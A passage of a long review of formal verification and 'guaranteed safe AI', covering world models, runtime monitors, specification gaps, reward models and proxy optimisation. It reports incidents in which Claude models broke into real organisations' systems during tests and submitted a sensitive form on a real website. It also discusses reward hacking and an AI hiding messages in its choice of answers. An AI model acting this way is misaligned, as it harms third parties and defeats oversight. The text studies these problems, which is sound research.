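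Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which rarely fall because engineers follow tested design rules. An AI could attach a proof in Lean that its bridge follows these rules. The same reader replied that the rules work because engineers want bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and search for a design that the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that current rules would not withstand such an adversary, and said that future proofs must cover every attack available to a stated class of attackers.

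It is hard to know how much detail a model of the world needs to support such proofs. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that reads some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof about the program would miss it, because in the usual model of a computer, reading one cell never changes another. He proposes designing systems so that simple models of them are accurate, as chip designers try to do by separating the digital circuit from the physics underneath. When another reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power and hit a bridge, as happened in Baltimore in 2024, he conceded that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, though they can limit the probability of a failure and the damage it does.

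That concession also settles the dispute over whether advocates were promising failure rates of zero, as Dickson thought. Tegmark and Omohundro came close to promising this, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help with models soon enough. He already expected it to help with proofs, as it since has. The evidence that it can help with models is weaker, as Claude's failure to model the actual code of the database etcd suggests.

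### Models that allow too much

Ammann's main remedy is over-approximation. The model has to allow everything the real system can do, and it may allow more. If nothing that can happen in the model causes harm, then nothing in reality does either. The shield for a wet road over-approximated a dry one. It is safe on both, but at speed 4 it requires nine free cells where six would be enough on a dry road, so the car sometimes slows down unnecessarily.

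For the DNA machine, Ammann would compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus into a cell. She would simulate a patch of cell membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a body. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells too, and it would not cover DNA inserted into cells by gene editing, which Dickson had also mentioned. Ammann says the full system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities.

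Omohundro's suggestion is stricter and easier to verify. The machine would make only sequences that a safety board has approved. The proof then concerns digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, not biology. However, every new sequence has to wait for the board's approval, and the board can be wrong.

Over-approximations also tend to get looser with time. Suppose a model of an aircraft allows its vertical acceleration to differ from the expected value by up to 1 m/s². After 10 seconds its height could be off by 50 metres, and after 40 seconds by 800 metres. This is one reason to believe Dickson's prediction that guarantees would cover only short periods.

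Ammann replies that guarantees over short periods can be enough. In a variant of the Simplex architecture, the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still rescue the system after the next two steps or so. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The advanced controller can then run indefinitely on a series of short guarantees, provided the backup has been verified.

### Aircraft

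Proofs about a collision-avoidance network's advisories do not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, added a model of flight. He used verification tools to find which advisories a network might give in each region of positions and speeds, then calculated every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's movements stayed within fixed limits. For some networks that give vertical or horizontal advisories, he found no unsafe encounters within those limits, but potentially unsafe ones appeared when he relaxed them.

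*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on earlier researchers' proofs of which advisories are safe in each situation, given a model of how aircraft fly. The new method checks that the network always chooses a safe one. It took about 20 minutes each to prove the network safe in the "do not climb" and "do not descend" cases. In the case for a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, it found the first counterexample within three minutes and 49,428 regions of counterexamples in five and a half hours. In one of them, the network first advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and then reverses the advice.

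Useful over-approximations are clearly feasible for aircraft, since the models were tight enough to prove some networks safe and to expose real faults in another. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, therefore overstated his case when he told Ammann it was "risible" to claim that such over-approximations are feasible. Dickson's statement that no physical system has a formal guarantee is also too strong, unless he means a guarantee without assumptions. An earlier formal analysis of ACAS X, the system that inspired these networks, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to advisories and have no mechanical faults.

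### A set of models for a camera

If a car's shield relies on a camera, the proof needs a model of the camera's mistakes. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build one by estimating from data how often the image-recognition network detects an obstacle at each distance, without modeling how the network works. They give the verifier a range of probabilities for each distance instead of a single number. The verifier then uses the worst value in each range, as a gatekeeper does under Knightian uncertainty.

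Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 180 of 200 images taken from 20 to 30 metres away. The detection rate is 90%, with a range of about 86% to 94% to allow for the limited number of images. This range is too narrow if the network detects 97% of obstacles at 20 metres but only 80% at 30 metres, because the car may be 30 metres away when it has to detect the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues also estimate this variation and widen the range to include it. If the car takes three pictures and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all three is 0.1% at a detection rate of 90% and eight times as high, 0.8%, at a rate of 80%.

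They prove that their models are conservative with high probability. In tests of automatic braking, including one with a widely used object detector in a driving simulator, the models were conservative, while simpler ones were not. But the guarantee depends on the data, so simulator images do not support a guarantee about a real street.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers can also check whether the world still fits the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into a monitor. The monitor checks whether the model allows the change from each observation to the next. If it doesn't, a backup takes over. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the monitor is correct, so the theorem about the model also holds for the real system as long as the observations fit the model.

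Hatfield-Dodds considers such monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee depends on a condition, which the monitor checks. He is right that calling a system "guaranteed safe" without qualification hides that condition.

The check may detect an error in the model too late. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its backup controller brakes when 28 metres remain because the model assumes that the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second. The brakes are worn and slow it by only 4 m/s every second. After a tenth of a second, the monitor detects the error because the speed is 19.6 m/s instead of 19.2. But the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it hits the wall at about 13 m/s. The backup relied on the same false assumption as the proof. The car would have had to test its brakes earlier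 to find the fault in time.

Sensor error adds a further delay. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.3 m/s, a measured drop of 0.4 m/s might be a real drop of 1.0 m/s, so the monitor cannot yet reject the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that the monitor can only partly observe. *CIPS* (2026) calculates how long a monitor can wait between checks without losing the guarantee.

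*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly. For example, no single observation can show whether the chance of a blackout is below 0.0001.

A false assumption about an AI's surroundings can also mislead the AI itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment describe four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

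### Learned world models

Writing models by hand is slow, so some researchers want AI systems to learn them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a simplified model of their environment, measure how far it differs from the real one, and pass the model and the error to a verifier. An agent could then keep every model that fits the data and change its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them, a rule taken from existing research on safe learning.

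The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges several obstacles. Existing methods for making safe changes need a lot of data and work mainly in small environments. Current estimates of a model's error are conservative, and they often assume that the agent will keep visiting the same places, but a learning agent changes where it goes. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that learns its way around a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there.

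If the robot has used the corridor 1,000 times without meeting a forklift, and conditions stay the same, it can be 95% confident that the risk per trip is below 0.3%. After only ten such trips through the shortcut, the same confidence level puts the risk there below 26%. A verifier that keeps separate error estimates for the two routes would reject the shortcut, while one that averages over all trips would probably allow it.

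### Power grids, markets and people

Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits well-understood, non-chaotic fields, such as controlling power grids. Electricity follows well-tested laws, and a grid operator doesn't have to predict what any one household will do. If a million households act independently and each uses 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt.

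An AI could undermine this by making people's choices less independent. Suppose it offers cheap electricity at midnight and a million car chargers switch on together. At 7 kilowatts each, they add 7,000 megawatts of demand. The AI's offer has made the model of demand wrong, even though the laws of electricity still hold.

In financial markets this problem is hard to avoid. Traders react to prices and to one another, and once an AI trades on a large scale, they also react to the AI. A model based on past prices describes a market without the AI. A cautious modeller could build a model that allows every possible reaction, including a crash after any trade. That model would be sound, but a gatekeeper using it would have to block every trade.

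Individual people are just as difficult to model. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. But she also wants to use it to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked her how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

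Her post does suggest a way to avoid one. The AI would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of its own choosing, too little to hide a message in. This works for a question such as "what is the smallest prime above a million?" But if a letter has 1,000 acceptable summaries, the choice among them can carry about ten bits. Ammann would allow some choice within a limit. Another reader proposed limiting the total number of bits that people receive from the AI, and admitted that nobody knows what number would be safe.

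## Where does security engineering's need for a specification fail?

A perfect model of the world would predict the results of an AI system's actions, but somebody would still have to decide which results are acceptable. Security engineers write such decisions down as a policy, a specification of what people and programs may do. An attack is a violation of the policy, so the word "attack" has no definite meaning without one.

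Suppose an employee copies her company's whole customer database to a memory stick. She is doing her job if she is in charge of backups, but she is probably stealing the data if she starts work for a competitor on Monday. The computer performs the same operations in both cases, so nobody can identify the theft without knowing what she was allowed to do.

A security policy divides a system's possible runs into permitted and forbidden ones. The system is secure if no attacker within the threat model can cause a forbidden run. If the policy permits everything, every system is secure, including one that publishes its users' passwords.

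Engineers can sometimes use an existing policy instead of writing their own. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program. Memory safety, which means that a program never writes outside its own memory, is universal, while "Every voter can only vote once" is specific to a voting program. Anthropic and Theorem could generate statements about 123 libraries automatically largely because "the program never crashes" can be stated without knowing what a library is for. A program can have a universal property and still violate a specific one, so a voting program that never crashes may still count a vote twice.

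### Compilers and browsers

Even ordinary software often lacks specific properties to prove. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes a scenario in which aliens will destroy humanity unless they receive a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified a smaller compiler. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody would know which properties to prove.

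According to Galois, a useful specification can usually be written in fairly simple mathematics and is easy to reason about. It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit such specifications, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. Galois calls such systems a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

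Its main example of a system outside the niche is the PDF document format. PDF has a well-maintained standard, and a billion devices can open the files. But when a document fails to open, people blame the program, so developers make their PDF readers repair faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but for most of them nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

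If a company's virus scanner and an employee's PDF reader repair the same file differently, the scanner may approve a harmless document while the employee opens a dangerous one. Nobody can call either program wrong without knowing what the file means. Galois spent several years formalising PDF for DARPA, but the resulting specification didn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

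Galois doesn't count how many systems can be specified. Its evidence comes from its own projects, and companies whose systems are easy to specify may have less reason to hire it. But Rozier (2016), who works on aerospace systems, reached a similar conclusion, calling specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Galois points out that compilers are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop, so new tools may make more systems easy to specify.

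Formal verification can be useful even when only a small part of a system can be specified. The HACMS helicopter flew safely with camera software that nobody had specified. Likewise, a PDF reader can be memory-safe even though nobody can define a PDF. However, engineers can't prove that the reader displays every document correctly.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Developers usually have some idea of what their program should do, even if they have not written it down. A logic bug breaks one of these unwritten rules. For example, a database might leave out a row that matches a search. The database does not crash, so a fuzzer cannot detect the mistake.

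Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment on whether AI can find these bugs. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers collected 21 bugs that developers had already fixed: nine from the database SQLite, eight from an image library and four from compression software. They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. They counted a bug as found if an input made the old and fixed versions give different results.

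The researchers compared four methods. In code review, the model read the code, formed hypotheses about mistakes and tested them. In an informal proof, it tried to argue that the code was correct, and any step that failed pointed to a possible bug. The other two methods combined the model with a fuzzer or with symbolic execution, which analyses code using symbols in place of particular values. They ran each method three times per bug, both with and without a statement of the rule that the bug broke.

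| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

(In the symbolic execution trial with the rule, the model noticed 13 bugs while reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.)

The code was the same in both settings, so the missing rule seems to explain why informal proofs found 13 fewer bugs. Newer models are much better at working out what developers intended. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had already built an agent that infers the intended properties of Python functions from their code and documentation and tests those properties.

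*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark runs turned up 316 other bugs. Models may have read about old bugs in their training data, but they could not have read about the 127 that nobody had disclosed. In separate tests, Claude found more than 100 errors in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. It also found a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, although the Rust compiler is supposed to reject such programs.

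In the benchmark, the researchers could recognise a correct answer because developers had already decided what the code should do and had fixed the code to match. The Rust bug had no fix to compare with, so one of the researchers asked Rust developers to confirm it, which they could do because Rust's guarantee about memory is clear. With an AI system, people often cannot supply the missing rule even after seeing the behaviour. This happens for at least five reasons, and in each case engineers can still specify something different.

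### Pedestrians

People can recognise a pedestrian but cannot define one in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man pushing a bicycle, but exclude a life-size photograph of a woman on the side of a bus. Certified robustness avoids the need for this definition by requiring only that small changes to an image do not change its label, so the label can still be wrong.

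Some formal-methods researchers suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead of its perception. The specification might require the car to always stay at least two metres from any object in its path. This describes distances in the world and does not mention pedestrians or pixels.

Engineers can then work out what the camera software has to do. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 25 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow. With the two-metre margin, the software has to report an object by the time it is 37 metres away. The car can still meet its specification if the software misses the object at 200 metres or mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist. The engineers therefore know which mistakes to look for, even though they have no definition of a correct label.

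The difficulty returns if the car has to treat some objects differently. A car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag may cause a crash behind it. The engineers could exempt objects that weigh less than 100 grams. That rule is still exact, but the camera software then has to tell a bag from a stone. How often it gets this wrong is an empirical question, and Cleaveland and colleagues showed how to estimate such error rates from data and include them in a proof.

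The reply works well when the danger is physical, because it turns part of the specification gap into a modelling gap, which engineers can reduce by measurement. It does not help much with a chatbot's medical advice, because no physical measurement distinguishes a good answer from a harmful one.

### A secret in two halves

Whether an output is harmful can depend on how someone uses it. Instructions for opening a certain lock may help a burglar or a tenant who has lost her key. A filter that checks only the text has to treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. The filter could also take into account the user's stated reason for wanting the instructions, but a burglar can claim to be the tenant.

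Outputs that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose a bank card's PIN is 4731, and a system outputs the number 8264 on Monday and 6467 on Tuesday. Their sum is 14731, whose last four digits are the PIN. If the system chose Monday's number at random and then calculated Tuesday's to fit, each number on its own is equally likely to be anything from 0000 to 9999, whatever the PIN is. No rule that judges one output at a time can detect the leak, unless it blocks all four-digit numbers.

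A rule about the whole history of outputs would do better, but it would have to cover every way of combining them. The outputs may also come from different accounts or different companies' AI systems, so possibly no one has the whole history.

Engineers can still specify which information reaches the system. If the model never receives a PIN or anything derived from it, no combination of its outputs can reveal more than a guess would. CaMeL's rules about where data may flow follow the same principle. Engineers can't withhold general knowledge that the model picked up in training, such as how locks work. In that case, a company can specify who may use the system and what equipment it may control, and these rules apply whatever the text means.

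### Somebody else's database

One reader of the exchange between Dickson and Omohundro, who advocates programs that come with proofs, accepted that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. He then asked how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers a bug, possibly an undiscovered one, in someone else's MySQL database.

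The rule about the motors concerns only the program and the machine it controls. The rule about the database concerns every computer that the program might contact, and "do no damage anywhere" would also cover every other kind of system. To state that last rule exactly, an engineer would need to describe all those systems and define what counts as damage to each. The reader thought that software was the easy case, because people can at least reproduce a database's behavior. He expected the same problem to be far harder for synthetic DNA in a human body.

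A program that never contacts anything would satisfy the rule, but it would be useless for most purposes. Engineers can instead divide the responsibility. The program's developers prove that it contacts only databases whose owners have agreed, sends only requests that the documentation allows, and sends at most ten per second. The owners are responsible for handling such requests safely.

The developers' conditions are all precise, and a wrapper could enforce them. But they do not establish that the database will survive, because that depends on what its owners have done. They also do not cover harm that involves no bug. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A rule requiring well-formed requests would have allowed a correctly completed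 form.

### Two fair lenders

Sometimes people can write the rule exactly but disagree about which rule to write. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two towns. In the first town 60 applicants would repay, and in the second 40 would. One person thinks it is fair to approve exactly those who would repay, while another thinks it is fair to approve the same share of applicants from each town.

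A program could check either rule afterwards, but no set of decisions can satisfy both. If the bank approves 50 people from each town, it has to refuse at least ten in the first town who would have repaid and lend to at least ten in the second who will not repay. Any other equal number also leads to at least 20 wrong decisions. A better specification language would not help, since both rules are already clear.

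Young points out that medicine still has no full specification of harm after millennia of effort. People still disagree, for example, about whether a dying patient is harmed by being kept alive in pain or by being allowed to die.

Lawyers and economists have dealt with a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that contracts usually have gaps because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write. The parties may leave gaps deliberately, expecting a third party such as a court to fill them later, when it will have better information.

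The bank could likewise specify a procedure. For example, its board must choose and publish the lending rule, the software must apply that rule to everyone, and a person must review any refusal within 14 days if the applicant asks. Engineers could verify the software's part. Applicants who think the board chose the wrong rule would still be right to say that nobody has proved the decisions fair.

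### Laws that change

A correct specification can also become outdated. Suppose a company had proved in 2015 that its chatbot followed every rule that then applied to chatbots. EU law now requires chatbot makers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The 2015 proof would still be correct, but it would not cover this requirement.

Ordinary software has this problem too. When Galois tells clients that their system does not match its specification, some reply that they changed that part six months ago. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* lists changing requirements as one reason specifications need continual updating. Changes in social norms are harder to follow because they may have no date on which they take effect. For instance, people may gradually stop accepting facial recognition in shops years before any law forbids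 it.

Nobody can write next decade's norms into a specification today, but engineers can specify how the specification changes. They can require that only authorised people alter it, that the system applies a new version within a day, and that every certificate identifies the version it covers and expires after a year. Whoever is authorised can permit almost anything, so the update mechanism needs strong protection.

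The rule's location affects how quickly engineers can change it. If the rule is in a wrapper, they can replace a few lines and repeat the proof. If a model learned the rule in training, they may have to retrain the model, and they will have no proof that it has stopped following the old rule.

### Optimising an incomplete goal

These gaps matter more when someone is looking for them, and the HACMS red team spent weeks looking for anything the engineers had overlooked. An AI system that optimises a goal can also find such gaps without hostile intent, because ignoring whatever the goal leaves out is often the easiest way to score higher.

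Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values L attributes of the world, and her utility U increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. She gives a robot a proxy, a goal that depends on only some of these attributes. The robot then changes the world so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

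Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of these four numbers, and the limit on resources is that their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose the system starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being:

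| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation first raises the true value to its maximum of 20. The true value then falls below its starting point while the proxy continues to rise. Designers who measure only revenue and engagement would have no reason to stop. A verifier could even prove that the last row maximises the goal the system was given.

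If the process converges, it always drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible values. If any diversity remained, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

This does not always make things worse overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, no attribute can keep rising or falling forever while the world stays feasible and utility stays above that level. Diminishing returns, with some further assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Second, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for any method of optimisation and for any proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with every attribute it includes.

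In the table, the second condition holds only for a modest loss. The true value stops falling at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot usefully go below zero. The loss could be unlimited only if an omitted attribute could keep falling and keep freeing resources.

The theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues to its limit, so it does not show that any particular recommendation system has passed the best point. It also does not apply to a system that stops once it has done well enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. In the example, it would have been ideal to stop at a proxy value of 10, but nobody could have worked that out from the proxy alone.

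Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main remedies. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the goal omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. But in the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, so the robot could not improve anything. The robot would also have to know which attributes the person cares about, which is the information its goal lacks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is a hard problem.

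The second remedy is to let the person change the goal regularly. At each stage she names the attributes that would bring her the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the example, a small amount of resources brings her seven times as much utility when spent on revenue as on diversity, so she should name revenue and engagement. By the second row, all four attributes would bring her the same utility for those resources, so she should stop the robot.

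Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind improve the true value, provided that the robot never sacrifices an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees for its goal. If the robot might waste those resources, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to observe all four attributes, including the community's well-being, which the designers left out of the goal and which is extremely hard to measure.

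## Can the missing specification be learned or elicited?

The designers of the recommendation system left community well-being out of its goal because it is hard to measure, but they could probably still tell a thriving community from a miserable one. People can often judge behaviour that they cannot define, and they can correct or vote on a rule that someone else has drafted. Researchers have tried several ways of using these abilities to obtain specifications.

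### Drafts that are too weak or too strong

An AI can write the first draft of the specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the title term to mean automatically translating people's informal wishes into statements that a program can check. These statements range from a few tests to a complete formal specification.

Users' wishes are often ambiguous. A user who wants to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may expect [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A specification must express one reading, and only the user can confirm which is right. Even if she can't read formal logic, she can judge examples, and a program can use them to test the specification.

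A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct result and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. To test for weakness, the program alters the result of a correct example in various ways and counts how many altered results the specification rejects.

Lahiri describes a GPT-4 specification for finding the numbers two lists have in common. It required every number in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it strong. The corrected version also requires every number the lists share to appear in the result. The table shows tests of both versions, and of a third that needlessly requires ascending order, on the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4.

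| Result | Correct? | GPT-4's version | Corrected version | Corrected, plus ascending order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3, 2 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2, 3, 5 | No | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2 | No | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Empty list | No | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

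GPT-4's version rejects only two of the four wrong results, and a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. This kind of test depends heavily on the examples. Without the second row, the test would not show that the last version is too strong.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, looks for useful examples automatically. It generates several programs from one request, finds inputs on which their results differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. AI-written specifications have also caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects.

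### CLEVER and its reference specifications

*CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original tests, no system completed all four steps for more than one problem.

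Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried newer AI agents. Over three runs with different instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%). It proved equivalence to the reference for only 67, mainly because 80 of the references were themselves arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

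One common mistake was to write "and" where "if" was correct. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. The specification "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it on every input. CLEVER's scoring also counts two specifications as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both, so any two impossible specifications count as equivalent.

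Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Claude completed proofs against 34 of the faulty specifications, and this was easiest where the mistake had made the specification weaker.

Current AI seems at least as good at writing specifications for small functions as the people who built the benchmark. The 98.8% is less certain than the count of faulty references because it relies on the agents' own judgement of what is valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected that judgement, but CLEVER's developers did not review it. *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, combines proofs with tests to avoid relying on equivalence to one reference.

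Ambiguity was harder to remove than error. For 13 problems, the reference specification was sound, but the agents had chosen a different, equally defensible reading. In the third run, the researchers asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. It produced 290 specifications, which matched the reference on only 11 of the problems.

A proof against an AI-written specification shows that the program does what the AI took the description to mean, so the user still has to check that interpretation. CLEVER's descriptions stated fairly precisely what each function should return, but no comparable description exists of a helpful answer to an arbitrary question.

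### Scores learned from comparisons

For qualities such as helpfulness, developers usually collect judgements instead. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response. In the standard method, if two responses score a and b, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

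A big advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define a good response. A reward model is also a program, so "every response scores at least 5" is a precise specification, and an engineer could in principle prove that a language model satisfies it.

But the proof would carry over every error in the reward model, just as BEAVER's toxicity guarantees carried over Detoxify's errors. To rule out those errors, the engineer would have to prove that the reward model agrees with people. That proof would need a specification of what people want, which is what the reward model was supposed to replace.

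Optimising for a reward model's score makes its errors matter more. Suppose the model gives 999 in every 1,000 responses a correct score between 0 and 10, but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, a score of 11. The model is 99.9% accurate on randomly sampled responses. If a system generates ten responses and picks the one with the highest score, it has a 1% chance of picking a worthless one. With 1,000 responses the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

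In 2023 Gao and colleagues measured this effect, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. As optimisation increased, the true quality of the responses first rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

Larger collections of judgements also help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, people can judge at most 2M responses, so the optimiser cannot do better than choose the best of those. If all of them are relevant to the prompt, its average gain is at most

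σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)).

A thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit by less than 40%. The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2K), where K measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If K grows faster, they risk optimising for the reward model's errors.

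In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, supplying up to 300,000 comparisons for training much smaller reward models. The best achievable quality followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to √M fitted much worse. The theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas real reward models generalise to some extent. The experiments also measured agreement with another trained model, so they cannot show how quickly a reward model approaches human judgement.

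In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They show that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does much worse than one acting at random unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The result covers nearly any imperfect goal, including those learned from comparisons or derived from a written constitution, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerned goals that omit something people value.

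The reason is that most of the outcomes such an agent could bring about look nothing like the world people value. Suppose only one goal in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would lead to an acceptable outcome without any information from the designers. Each bit of information can at best double the chance of an acceptable outcome, so the designers need around 1,000 well-chosen bits. Whether that is practical depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which nobody has measured. The result does not apply to goals that judge actions directly, as when an AI learns to imitate people. For the goals it covers, Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes.

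### Acting only when the candidates agree

A system can also keep many candidate specifications instead of trusting one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the goal that designers write as evidence of what they want, interpreted in light of the situations they had in mind. If a delivery robot's designers were thinking of roads and grass, their goal is poor evidence of what they want the robot to do about wet cement. The robot therefore considers many goals that agree about roads and grass but differ about cement.

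Suppose the robot can take a short cut across the cement. The short cut scores 10 under 95 of 100 candidate goals and −20 under the other five, while the detour scores 6 under all 100. The short cut's average is 8.5, so a robot that used the average would drive through the cement. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a planner that penalises disagreement among the candidates. If the penalty is one standard deviation, about 6.5 here, the short cut's score falls to about 2 and the robot takes the detour. The detour scores 4 points less than the short cut if the 95 candidates are right, but 26 points more if the other five are.

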